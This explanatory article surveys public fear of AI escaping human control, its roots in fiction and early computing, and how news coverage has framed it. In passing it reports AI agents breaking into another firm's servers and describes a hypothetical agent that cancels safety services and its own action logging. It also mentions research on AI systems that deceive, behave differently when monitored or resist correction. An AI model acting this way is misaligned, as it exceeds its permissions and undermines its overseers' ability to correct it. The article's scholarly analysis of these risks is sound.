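# Public fear of autonomous AI escaping human control: what people believe, what the media report, and how accurate the reports are

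## What is the fear that AI will escape human control?

The fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will escape human control is the worry that people will build machines that can act on their own and then be unable to correct, limit or switch them off. Stories of robot revolts made the idea familiar long before anyone could build such a machine, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it seriously in the early decades of computing. It became central to public debate in 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another firm, Hugging Face.

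The fear contains three claims, which surveys and news stories often don't distinguish. The first is that AI able to act without its makers is inevitable. The second is that people may be unable to control such AI once they have it. The third is that uncontrolled AI may treat its makers badly, by neglecting, ruling or killing them.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. Someone who campaigns for a ban on the most advanced AI may well think it uncontrollable, but has little reason to campaign if they also think it inevitable. An engineer may be equally certain that firms will build autonomous AI and that the off switch will work. Someone else may expect a loss of control and not mind much, because they suppose the machines will be kind. So when people say they worry about AI getting out of hand, a pollster cannot tell from that answer alone which claim they have in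 mind.

AI could also treat people badly without being hostile to them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the arguments people make about AI risk, separates a hostile uprising from two arguments that don't require hostility. One is that AI minds may be too alien for humans to understand, and the other is that people will lose their say once machines make the decisions. The alien-minds argument came up about as often as the uprising (five times against four), though these counts are very small.

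The most extreme form of ill treatment is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, describes the AI version as a system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. "Indirect" covers a system that wipes people out as a side effect of some other aim. Discussions of this kind usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

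### Autonomy, and how much of it exists already

An autonomous AI system carries out long tasks and chooses its own steps without a person approving each one. Most current examples are AI agents, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) connected to software tools so that they can run programs, send email or use websites. The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that it may cover a system that merely uses a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, and one that adapts over time. The confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it an instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

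In December 2026, agents already do long tasks unaided. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that, according to OpenAI, agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They still fail three times out of four on one kind of complex coding task. The research institute Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a smaller trial that February, AI had failed every task. Part of the inevitability claim is therefore out of date, because autonomous AI in this modest sense has arrived, though these scores suggest that superintelligence has not.

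The people who build AI agents partly decide how much further autonomy goes. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. They imagine asking an agent for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, then change only the user's role, keeping the agent, its tools and the request the same. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. Two levels up, the agent drafts the plan, does the reading and checks back for preferences, and the user may have no means of taking over directly. At the highest level, the user only observes.

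Autonomous AI is not literally inevitable, because a capable agent can still stop and ask before every action. But many firms each decide whether their agents will do this, and an agent that keeps asking is slower and costs more to run than one that does not. People who call autonomous AI inevitable are predicting that competing companies and governments will not hold back. Evidence about what machines can do will not settle that prediction, because it is about how people will behave.

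### An agent told to cut costs

Suppose a food wholesaler connects an AI agent to its accounts, contracts and email, and a manager tells it to cut running costs by a tenth before the end of the quarter. The agent reads several hundred contracts, compares prices, renegotiates the phone bill and cancels anything that looks unused, including the alarm service for the cold store, where the alarm has not gone off in three years. In August the cooling fails overnight, no alarm sounds, and the firm loses its stock.

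The agent was autonomous, since nobody approved the cancellations individually. It was far from self-sufficient, because it ran on rented computers and on electricity that other people generated, and the firm paid the bill. The story doesn't require it to be conscious, that is, to have any experience of its own. It also wasn't hostile, since it did what the manager typed, although the manager meant something slightly different.

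Engineers call this goal misspecification, meaning that the stated goal is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. The wholesaler is invented, but researchers have produced the same pattern in experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Bengio and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as a separate fault, in which a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

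People often assume that a machine must become conscious before it can be dangerous. VanRullen thinks they are confusing consciousness with intelligence, and argues that only intelligence bears directly on how much of a threat a system could be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that a system without consciousness could still be a risk if it can tell when someone is monitoring it and behaves differently when nobody is.

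If the manager had told the agent to drop safety checks that the law requires, the story would be an example of misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Misuse and loss of control can also happen together. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI.

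### Self-sufficiency is a much higher bar

Some people imagine AI that no longer needs its makers. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined such AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to keep power stations running, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked the abilities this would require, but thought such a population would more likely than not exist within ten years.

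Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their brains, which are improving fast. Lee points to their bodies, because their hands cannot match human touch and their motors wear out too soon to be worth the money. He also doubts that AI could learn the unwritten know-how of the people who run chip factories. His favourite evidence is a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed close to widespread use six years earlier but still has not reached it. That record is some evidence for his view, but it comes from a period when AI was much less able to help with the engineering.

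The date when AI could maintain itself without people matters a good deal for extinction, because AI that killed everyone before then would stop working too. It matters much less for control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over while still depending on people for physical work. Lee, the sceptic of the two, grants that an AI model could in theory run a whole society of humans wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. AI's continued need for human labour is therefore weak reassurance that it won't take control.

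### What counts as losing control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system when they want to. The cold-store accident was not a loss of control, because the manager could have cut off the agent's access at any time. But to save money, the agent might also have cancelled the service that records its actions. If it had, and the only other person with the administrator's password had left in the same round of cuts, the firm would have been partway to losing control, without any malice involved.

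Official definitions set different thresholds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring that the system operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to getting control back. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a much lower one. Its list of qualifying behaviour includes pursuing goals other than those the operators intended, which, read literally, covers what the wholesaler's agent did.

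Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these definitions and warned that the confusion makes people more likely to raise false alarms over minor events and to miss serious ones. They propose three degrees. A "deviation", such as the spoiled stock, causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A headline saying AI is "out of control" could refer to any of the three.

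Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to hold for a severe loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, which includes hiding what it does and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use that ability. And people must have deployed it with access to important systems and permission to act in them. Experts disagree widely about how likely all three are to occur together. Some find extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

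Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think most of this discussion starts from the wrong idea of control. They define control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a good harvest. People can lose this kind of control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control and the AI involved is far less capable than a superintelligence. Unlike talk of off switches, this definition covers a gradual dependence on systems that people still have the formal power to stop. But it is also very broad. They say such losses have been possible for a long time, which makes the definition hard to use to judge whether a particular news story about runaway AI is true.

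### What papers print and what people say

A newspaper could report the cold-store loss under the headline "Rogue AI kills alarm, destroys tonnes of food" or "Wholesaler let software cancel safety contracts unchecked". These headlines frame the same event differently. A frame is the choice of what a report stresses, which suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. Readers of the first headline will probably conclude that someone should restrain AI, while readers of the second may hold the wholesaler responsible.

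Calling an AI "rogue" is also anthropomorphism, the habit of describing a machine in terms of human intentions, feelings or character. Some anthropomorphism is hard to avoid because English has few neutral verbs for what an agent does, and researchers use human words too. Bengio and colleagues list "deception" among the abilities relevant to loss of control, but explain in a note that they define such terms purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming the system is conscious. People who read "AI deceives its makers" in a newspaper are rarely given that explanation.

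Researchers use content analysis to study media coverage and surveys to study public opinion. A content analysis codes or counts what a defined set of articles says, such as how many stories about AI agents in five newspapers over a year used the word "rogue", or how many named the operator as responsible. It cannot show whether anyone believed the articles or read past the headlines. A survey measures what people say when asked, which depends on the question. Far more people will agree that uncontrollable AI worries them than will mention it unprompted when asked about the country's problems.

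When alarming stories and worried survey answers increase together, the stories may have made the public more worried, editors may have followed their readers' concerns, or both the public and editors may have reacted to the same event. One way to distinguish these explanations is to show different stories to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers afterwards.

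## Where does the story of machines turning on their makers come from?

Writers told stories about creations that turn on their makers for more than a century before anyone built an electronic computer. Each retelling changed who the rebel was and why it rebelled. From 1951, a few mathematicians argued seriously that machines might take control, and some named the stories they had in mind.

### From Frankenstein to the robot revolt

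In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living being rather than a machine, finds it horrifying to look at and abandons it. The creature takes revenge by killing people Victor loves. Neglect makes the creature dangerous, so a reader can blame Victor at least as much as the creature. The creature also asks for a mate, and Victor refuses because their offspring might become "a race of devils" that endangers all of humanity.

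Samuel Butler applied the idea to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people were helping to evolve. Each improvement gave them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He wrote that it was "simply a question of time" before machines ruled the world.

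Butler was sure that machine rule was inevitable, but he expected the machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly. Machines would need humans to feed them, mend them and build more of them, and if humanity died out, he thought, the machines would be as badly off or worse. Cotra and Lee were still arguing about that dependence in 2026. Yet Butler also called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is unclear how much of this he meant, since in the letter he also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. He devoted three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) to the argument, and set the novel in a country whose people believed it and banned machinery.

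In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, humanity's successors are workers with a grievance. Čapek wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague the next year. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for drudgery or servitude. His Robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and Seton Hill University's guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* compares them to the products of genetic engineering. According to the introduction to an English edition of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the revolt starts after a scientist at the Robot factory secretly changes the formula to make a few hundred Robots more like people, which is enough for them to lead the rest. The Robots win easily because they far outnumber humans and people have long used them as soldiers.

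The Robots then discover that they have lost the instructions for making more Robots, and their factories produce only "bloody chunks of meat". Like Butler's machines, they have won power without becoming self-sufficient. Čapek was irritated that London critics talked so much about the Robots, and replied that he had been much more interested in the men.

### Asimov's laws, and computers that follow orders

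By the 1940s, the idea of machines revolting was familiar enough that Isaac Asimov named the public's fear of it the "Frankenstein complex". In response, he gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that Asimov's laws of robotics are "a storytelling device". People sometimes discuss them as if engineers could install them, and Dihal finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Asimov's plots tend to depend on the laws having results nobody wanted. In "Little Lost Robot", engineers weaken the first law in a few robots so the robots will stop interfering with dangerous work. An irritated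 man tells one of them to go and lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among dozens of identical robots.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humans completely lose control to obedient robots, without any rebellion. The robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid anything that carries a risk of injury and medically alter the brains of people who are unhappy with the restrictions.

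Computers began to replace robots as the villains in the 1960s. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States puts a computer in charge of its defences to prevent war. The computer does so by taking over the world and killing enough people to force the rest to obey. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), decides that the crew's readiness to switch it off threatens the mission, and kills most of them. HAL's story made the off switch central to the plot, and engineers still often begin discussions of AI control with the off switch.

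*The Terminator* (1984) returned to machines that openly hate people. A military network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots until a human resistance defeats it. *The Matrix* (1999) added the idea that people could lose control without finding out. In that film the machines have already won, and they keep people in a simulated world so convincing that most never notice.

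### Turing, Wiener and Good take it seriously

Alan Turing gave two talks for BBC radio in 1951 that people still quote as warnings. In one, he said that humans should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) treats this remark as one of the starting points for the idea of artificial superintelligence. In the other talk, Turing went further, saying that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

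*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article on Oxford University Press's blog, argues that Turing was making fun of a panic in the newspapers when he described the danger. Its evidence is that he cited a satirist, Butler, and compared the danger to that of being overtaken by pigs or rats. Reporters in the late 1940s did warn that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to degenerate serfs. Enthusiasts made large claims too. In 1946 Lord Mountbatten announced that a "revolution of the mind" had arrived, and spoke of machines designed to show choice and judgement and to play mediocre chess.

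Turing went on to say that nobody worries about pigs and rats because their intelligence has hardly increased, whereas the danger from machines was "much closer" and, though remote, "not astronomically remote". He was probably teasing people who took human superiority for granted, but serious about the danger.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the popular belief that a machine can only give back what somebody put into it, and so must always remain under its maker's control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited working programs that learned to play checkers by adjusting how much weight they gave to each feature of the board. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

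Wiener's main worry was that machines act so fast that a person with the power to stop one may not find out in time that it needs stopping. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His darker example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules leave out something the country cares about, such as its survival, the machine may sacrifice it to win on points.

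Wiener took his illustrations from old stories. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell to stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's point was that machines, like the magic in these tales, carry out requests literally. But he also compared machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Wiener was therefore using two different explanations of how people lose control, because the slave, unlike the broom, has wishes of his own.

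In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, gave an argument for why the change would be sudden. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

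Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote Good nearly always drop this half of the sentence. A reference page by the website History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, does end the quotation just before it, while *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, gives the whole sentence. Good reads as a pure optimist without the condition, but the full sentence shows that he was relying on the machine to explain how to control it, which is a weak plan.

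Good began the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a short autobiography that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop machines taking over. Good had already told an IBM audience in 1959 that the result could be either utopia or extermination, so his view changed less than is suggested by Barrat, who found the document among Good's papers and calls the change a U-turn. But by 1998 Good had lost confidence that anyone could control the outcome.

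### Popular books and open letters

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, brought the argument to general readers in *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought a machine takeover was almost inevitable. He expected employers to keep automating to save money, and armies to give weapons more autonomy because their rivals did. He also argued that if machines could modify themselves, any that happened to develop a will to survive would be harder to switch off. Much of this argument is about human competition, and it has held up better than the publisher's forecast that robots would have the brain power of cats within five years.

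Warwick also wrote as though machines already had motives. He suggested that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had deliberately let the world champion Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing that it was the better player. The reviewer John Durant objected to this passage, arguing that computers express human power: "we use the machines; they don't use us."

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine could be brilliant at reaching goals and still have a goal that no sane person would choose, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips or paperclip factories.

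Researchers then began to sign public statements. In January 2015 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, called in mild terms for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a more alarming statement, a single sentence asking governments to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind such warnings, that a speech to the European Parliament repeated this statement.

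The sentence gained signatures partly because it did not specify whether AI would cause extinction by escaping control or through misuse, so a person could sign while believing only one of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were much more specific in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI through training, without being able to choose exactly what it will want, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would use up what humans need to live. They want governments to stop its development by treaty. As the "if" in their title suggests, they do not think the outcome is inevitable, unlike Butler, Warwick and the older Good. The middle of the book is an invented story about an AI called Sable.

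### Hopes and fears in pairs

Intelligent machines also appear in cheerful stories, which are closely related to the frightening ones. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. In their scheme, whether people get the hope or the fear depends on whether they control the machines.

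| Hope | Matching fear | How one becomes the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity | People alter themselves until they lose their identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence | People become unnecessary |
| Gratification: machines that meet every desire | Alienation | People stop needing one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising | The power turns on the people who built it |

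The fear of revolt therefore belongs with the wish for power over enemies. Colossus and Skynet fit this pairing well, since governments built both as weapons. *R.U.R.* fits less well, because the factory sells Robots to free people from work, and the Robots rise only after humans have become superfluous and stopped having children. Wiener's slave owner also wanted an easier life, not conquest. The robots in "With Folded Hands" never rise, so Cave and Dihal's scheme would presumably count that story under obsolescence, although its people have less control over their lives than the survivors in *The Terminator*. A search for stories about loss of control that covers only "uprising" will therefore miss some of them.

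### How film plots differ from researchers' scenarios

Researchers who expect disaster from AI disagree with almost every part of the standard film plot, in which the machines hate people, fight them for years and lose.

Researchers who warn about AI expect it to be indifferent to people, not malicious as in films. Stephen Hawking said the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and compared humanity to an anthill in a valley that engineers, who have nothing against ants, are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. Skynet turns murderous the moment it becomes self-aware, but the researchers think self-awareness explains very little and the danger comes from a goal that leaves out what people care about. They also expect such a system to resist correction, for reasons other than hatred.

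Researchers also tend to doubt that there would be a war. A system far more intelligent than its opponents would have no reason to send humanoid robots with guns, which are slow and give people a chance to shoot back. An engineered disease would be more efficient, and the victims might not know who had attacked them. This would make a poor film plot because the heroes would die too early. Bostrom calls people's tendency to find a scenario more believable when it would make a good plot "good story bias".

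The contrast is less sharp for older fiction. Colossus and Williamson's robots do what their makers asked, so they are closer to Bostrom's paperclip machine than to Skynet. Some researchers, including Chin and colleagues, worry about slower losses of control that don't require superintelligence.

### Did the fear come from the films?

Critics often dismiss the worry as science fiction. The Wire's *Thinking Intelligently About Machine Intelligence* calls fear of a machine takeover one of the crudest forms of thinking about machines, and finds it in *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* objects that Bostrom's paperclip machine comes "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem from 1797.

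City AM correctly traces the paperclip machine to the fable of the enchanted broom, which Wiener also used in 1960. But the article also says Bostrom expects machines to be hostile, and neither the paperclip machine nor the broom is hostile. The fable illustrates a problem with instructions that engineers also meet in real software.

Turing, Wiener and Good all made their arguments before *2001* reached cinemas, so they could not have taken them from the film. Its director, Stanley Kubrick, consulted Good, so ideas also passed from researcher to film. It would be fairer to say that the early researchers borrowed from books, since Turing and Wiener both cited Butler. Good, however, wrote that his remarks deserved emphasis "outside of science fiction", and his argument does not depend on a story.

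Even if the fear came directly from fiction, it could still be justified. Fiction can inspire real technology. Tim Berners-Lee has named Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), a story about a telephone network that becomes conscious and takes over the world, as one of his inspirations for the World Wide Web. Whether people could lose control of AI depends on what AI systems can do and on how people build and supervise them.

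There is little evidence about what the public took from films. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator*, and six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which is about a robot child who wants his mother to love him. People can absorb an idea from a film without mentioning the film, and Cave and colleagues say the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

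The survey also asked whether people had come across the idea that computers might become more powerful than humans. Some 48% of men had, compared with 39% of women, and Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because writers long aimed science fiction at boys. Recognition was also lower among people with less education and income (39%, compared with 47% of those with more). This surprised the researchers because British tabloids push the idea heavily, often illustrating quite dull AI stories with the Terminator's metal skeleton. If those pictures were the main source of the fear, one would expect recognition to be higher among people with less education and income.

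The films' clearest contribution is the image of a vengeful humanoid robot with red eyes. Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger of losing control very seriously, has complained that *The Terminator* gives a false idea of how engineers build AI systems.

That picture is also local, because Cave and Dihal drew their four pairs from English-language Western works. Japan's best-known fictional robot is Astro Boy, a heroic android with human emotions, and Cave and colleagues mention that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than others about having an AI as a friend. Friendly stories may not explain this difference. English-language fiction has friendly machines too, including the android Data in *Star Trek* and the gentle robot of Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", yet British respondents were far more often concerned than excited about computers becoming more powerful than people.

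## How has news coverage of losing control changed?

Studies that counted the contents of news articles found that loss of control was a minor subject compared with jobs, deception and privacy. The newest sample ends in October 2024. British tabloids often illustrate dull AI stories with the Terminator's metal skeleton, which might lead readers to suppose that the press covers little else. Loss of control did take up a growing share of coverage between the 1980s and the 2010s, and the tone of AI news in general became more alarmed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

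### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the more than three million articles the New York Times published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic or pessimistic the paragraph was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. One concern on the list was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz defined as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet as an example.

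Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. AI news coverage grew sharply after 2009, and the number of both kinds increased.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control nevertheless more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Complaints that AI was not making progress were common in the late 1980s and peaked in 1988, when AI companies were failing to deliver what they had promised. Loss of control may have received less coverage then because AI didn't seem to work well enough to be feared.

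The evidence that mentions rose is stronger than the evidence that they tripled. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so the starting figure for the 1980s probably comes from a handful of articles. A mention also counted if only one of the three workers marked it. Fast and Horvitz chose this lenient rule after checking it on another concern, the military use of AI. About a fifth of the paragraphs that at least one worker had marked did not express that concern, but requiring two votes would have missed 41% of the paragraphs that did. The workers judged old and new paragraphs in the same exercise, so a change in readers' standards over the years cannot explain the rise.

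Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from the discussion site Reddit. Talk of losing control changed in a similar way there from 2010 to 2015. This suggests that the trend extended beyond one newspaper, although Reddit users read and share the news, so their posts are not independent evidence.

Some of the rise came from researchers' own worries. In 2009 the newspaper reported that computer scientists, who had met at Asilomar in California, were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, one of the people who measured the coverage, co-chaired the panel and so helped to cause some of that coverage.

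### Whom reporters rely on

Journalists need people to explain AI to them, and many of those people work for companies that sell it. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, raised the concern that the industry's view dominated. It found that activists, academics and the general public received less attention, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024).

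The coverage also relied on a small circle of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Brennen and others of thirty years of British and American news. The ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both countries, women made up only 6% of the experts, and reporters favoured experts from industry over those at universities. The writers were also a small group. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman sampled from four British and American outlets.

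Industry sources can make news coverage more reassuring or more alarming. The optimism of the earlier coverage is consistent with a reassuring influence. But the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and a reporter who quotes them on it is also relying on industry. A count of who gets quoted therefore cannot show whether industry made the news calmer or more frightening.

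### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they report a tenfold increase in their abstract. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so even sixfold may be too high.

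To see how the language changed, the researchers counted semantic frames, which are narrower than the frames that shape a whole news report. A semantic frame is a standard situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles people and things play in it. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" triggers the frame called Warning. The artists fill its Speaker role, and the use of the images fills its Topic role.

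The researchers picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. They then ran a program trained on FrameNet, a hand-made catalogue of semantic frames, which attached about 420,000 frame labels to those sentences. They counted each frame before and after the launch and divided each count by the total number of labels in the same period, because the growth in AI news would otherwise have made every frame seem to rise sharply.

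The program found the Warning frame 37 times before the launch and 845 times after it, about a 23-fold increase. The total number of labels grew seven- to eightfold, so warnings roughly tripled as a share of all labels, from about 8 in every 10,000 to about 23. Because the first count was only 37, the true increase in that share could plausibly be anywhere from twofold to fourfold.

The warnings were not necessarily about losing control. The shares of labels for catastrophe, killing and fear did not change by a statistically significant amount. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can, made up about 1.9% of the total both before and after the launch. Their number rose from 15 to 100, so a regular news reader would have met the idea far more often.

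Two of the researchers also read 200 sentences with a danger-related frame from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Before the launch, AI more often appeared in a neutral role or as protection against some other danger. Much of the change came from stories about people misusing AI for fraud and cheating in exams. But broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these vague threats may involve loss of control, but readers can't tell when a sentence mentions only "the dangers of AI".

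Ryazanov and colleagues also expected chatbots to affect anthropomorphism. The share of sentences that presented AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.2% to 2.3%, even though their number rose from 190 to 1,011. Before the launch, many of these sentences came from picture stories about how AI "thinks" a celebrity will look at sixty. Afterward, phrases such as "AI said" became more common. The method missed other kinds of anthropomorphism, such as calling a chatbot "she", and the two readers disagreed about more than a third of the sentences they checked. The reader trained in computer science saw less anthropomorphism than the one trained in social science.

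Company heads and politicians seem to have become more prominent. The share of labels for leadership rose by about 70%, and the share for statements by nearly 40%. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had probably worsened the reliance on industry. But they did not identify who was speaking, and the leadership label covers presidents as well as chief executives.

The mix of outlets changed at the same time, which complicates all these comparisons. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before the launch, and coverage on the Indian sites grew about tenfold, so the language of AI news could have shifted partly because different newsrooms were writing it. The sample also ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all coverage of the statement.

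Roe and Perkins studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and, according to Ryazanov and colleagues, noticed a general effort to demystify AI and language models. Many journalists were evidently trying to explain the new technology while others were passing on warnings about it.

### How much of the bad news is about losing control?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured how often the news mentioned different dangers of AI. They collected 42,853 articles about AI that 168 outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that described a harm or risk, summarise each harm in a sentence, and sort the sentences into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

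| Danger | Share of articles describing a harm or risk |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and political misuse, including misinformation | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |

The existential category, at 7.2%, covers loss of control, human extinction and AI that works against human interests, so loss of control alone must have a smaller share, unless other categories hold many more cases. Other categories do include some, such as a worry that AI could invent financial products too complicated for anyone to control, which was classed as harm to society. The percentages also leave out articles that mentioned no harm. Of all the AI articles in the sample, less than 3% fall into the existential category.

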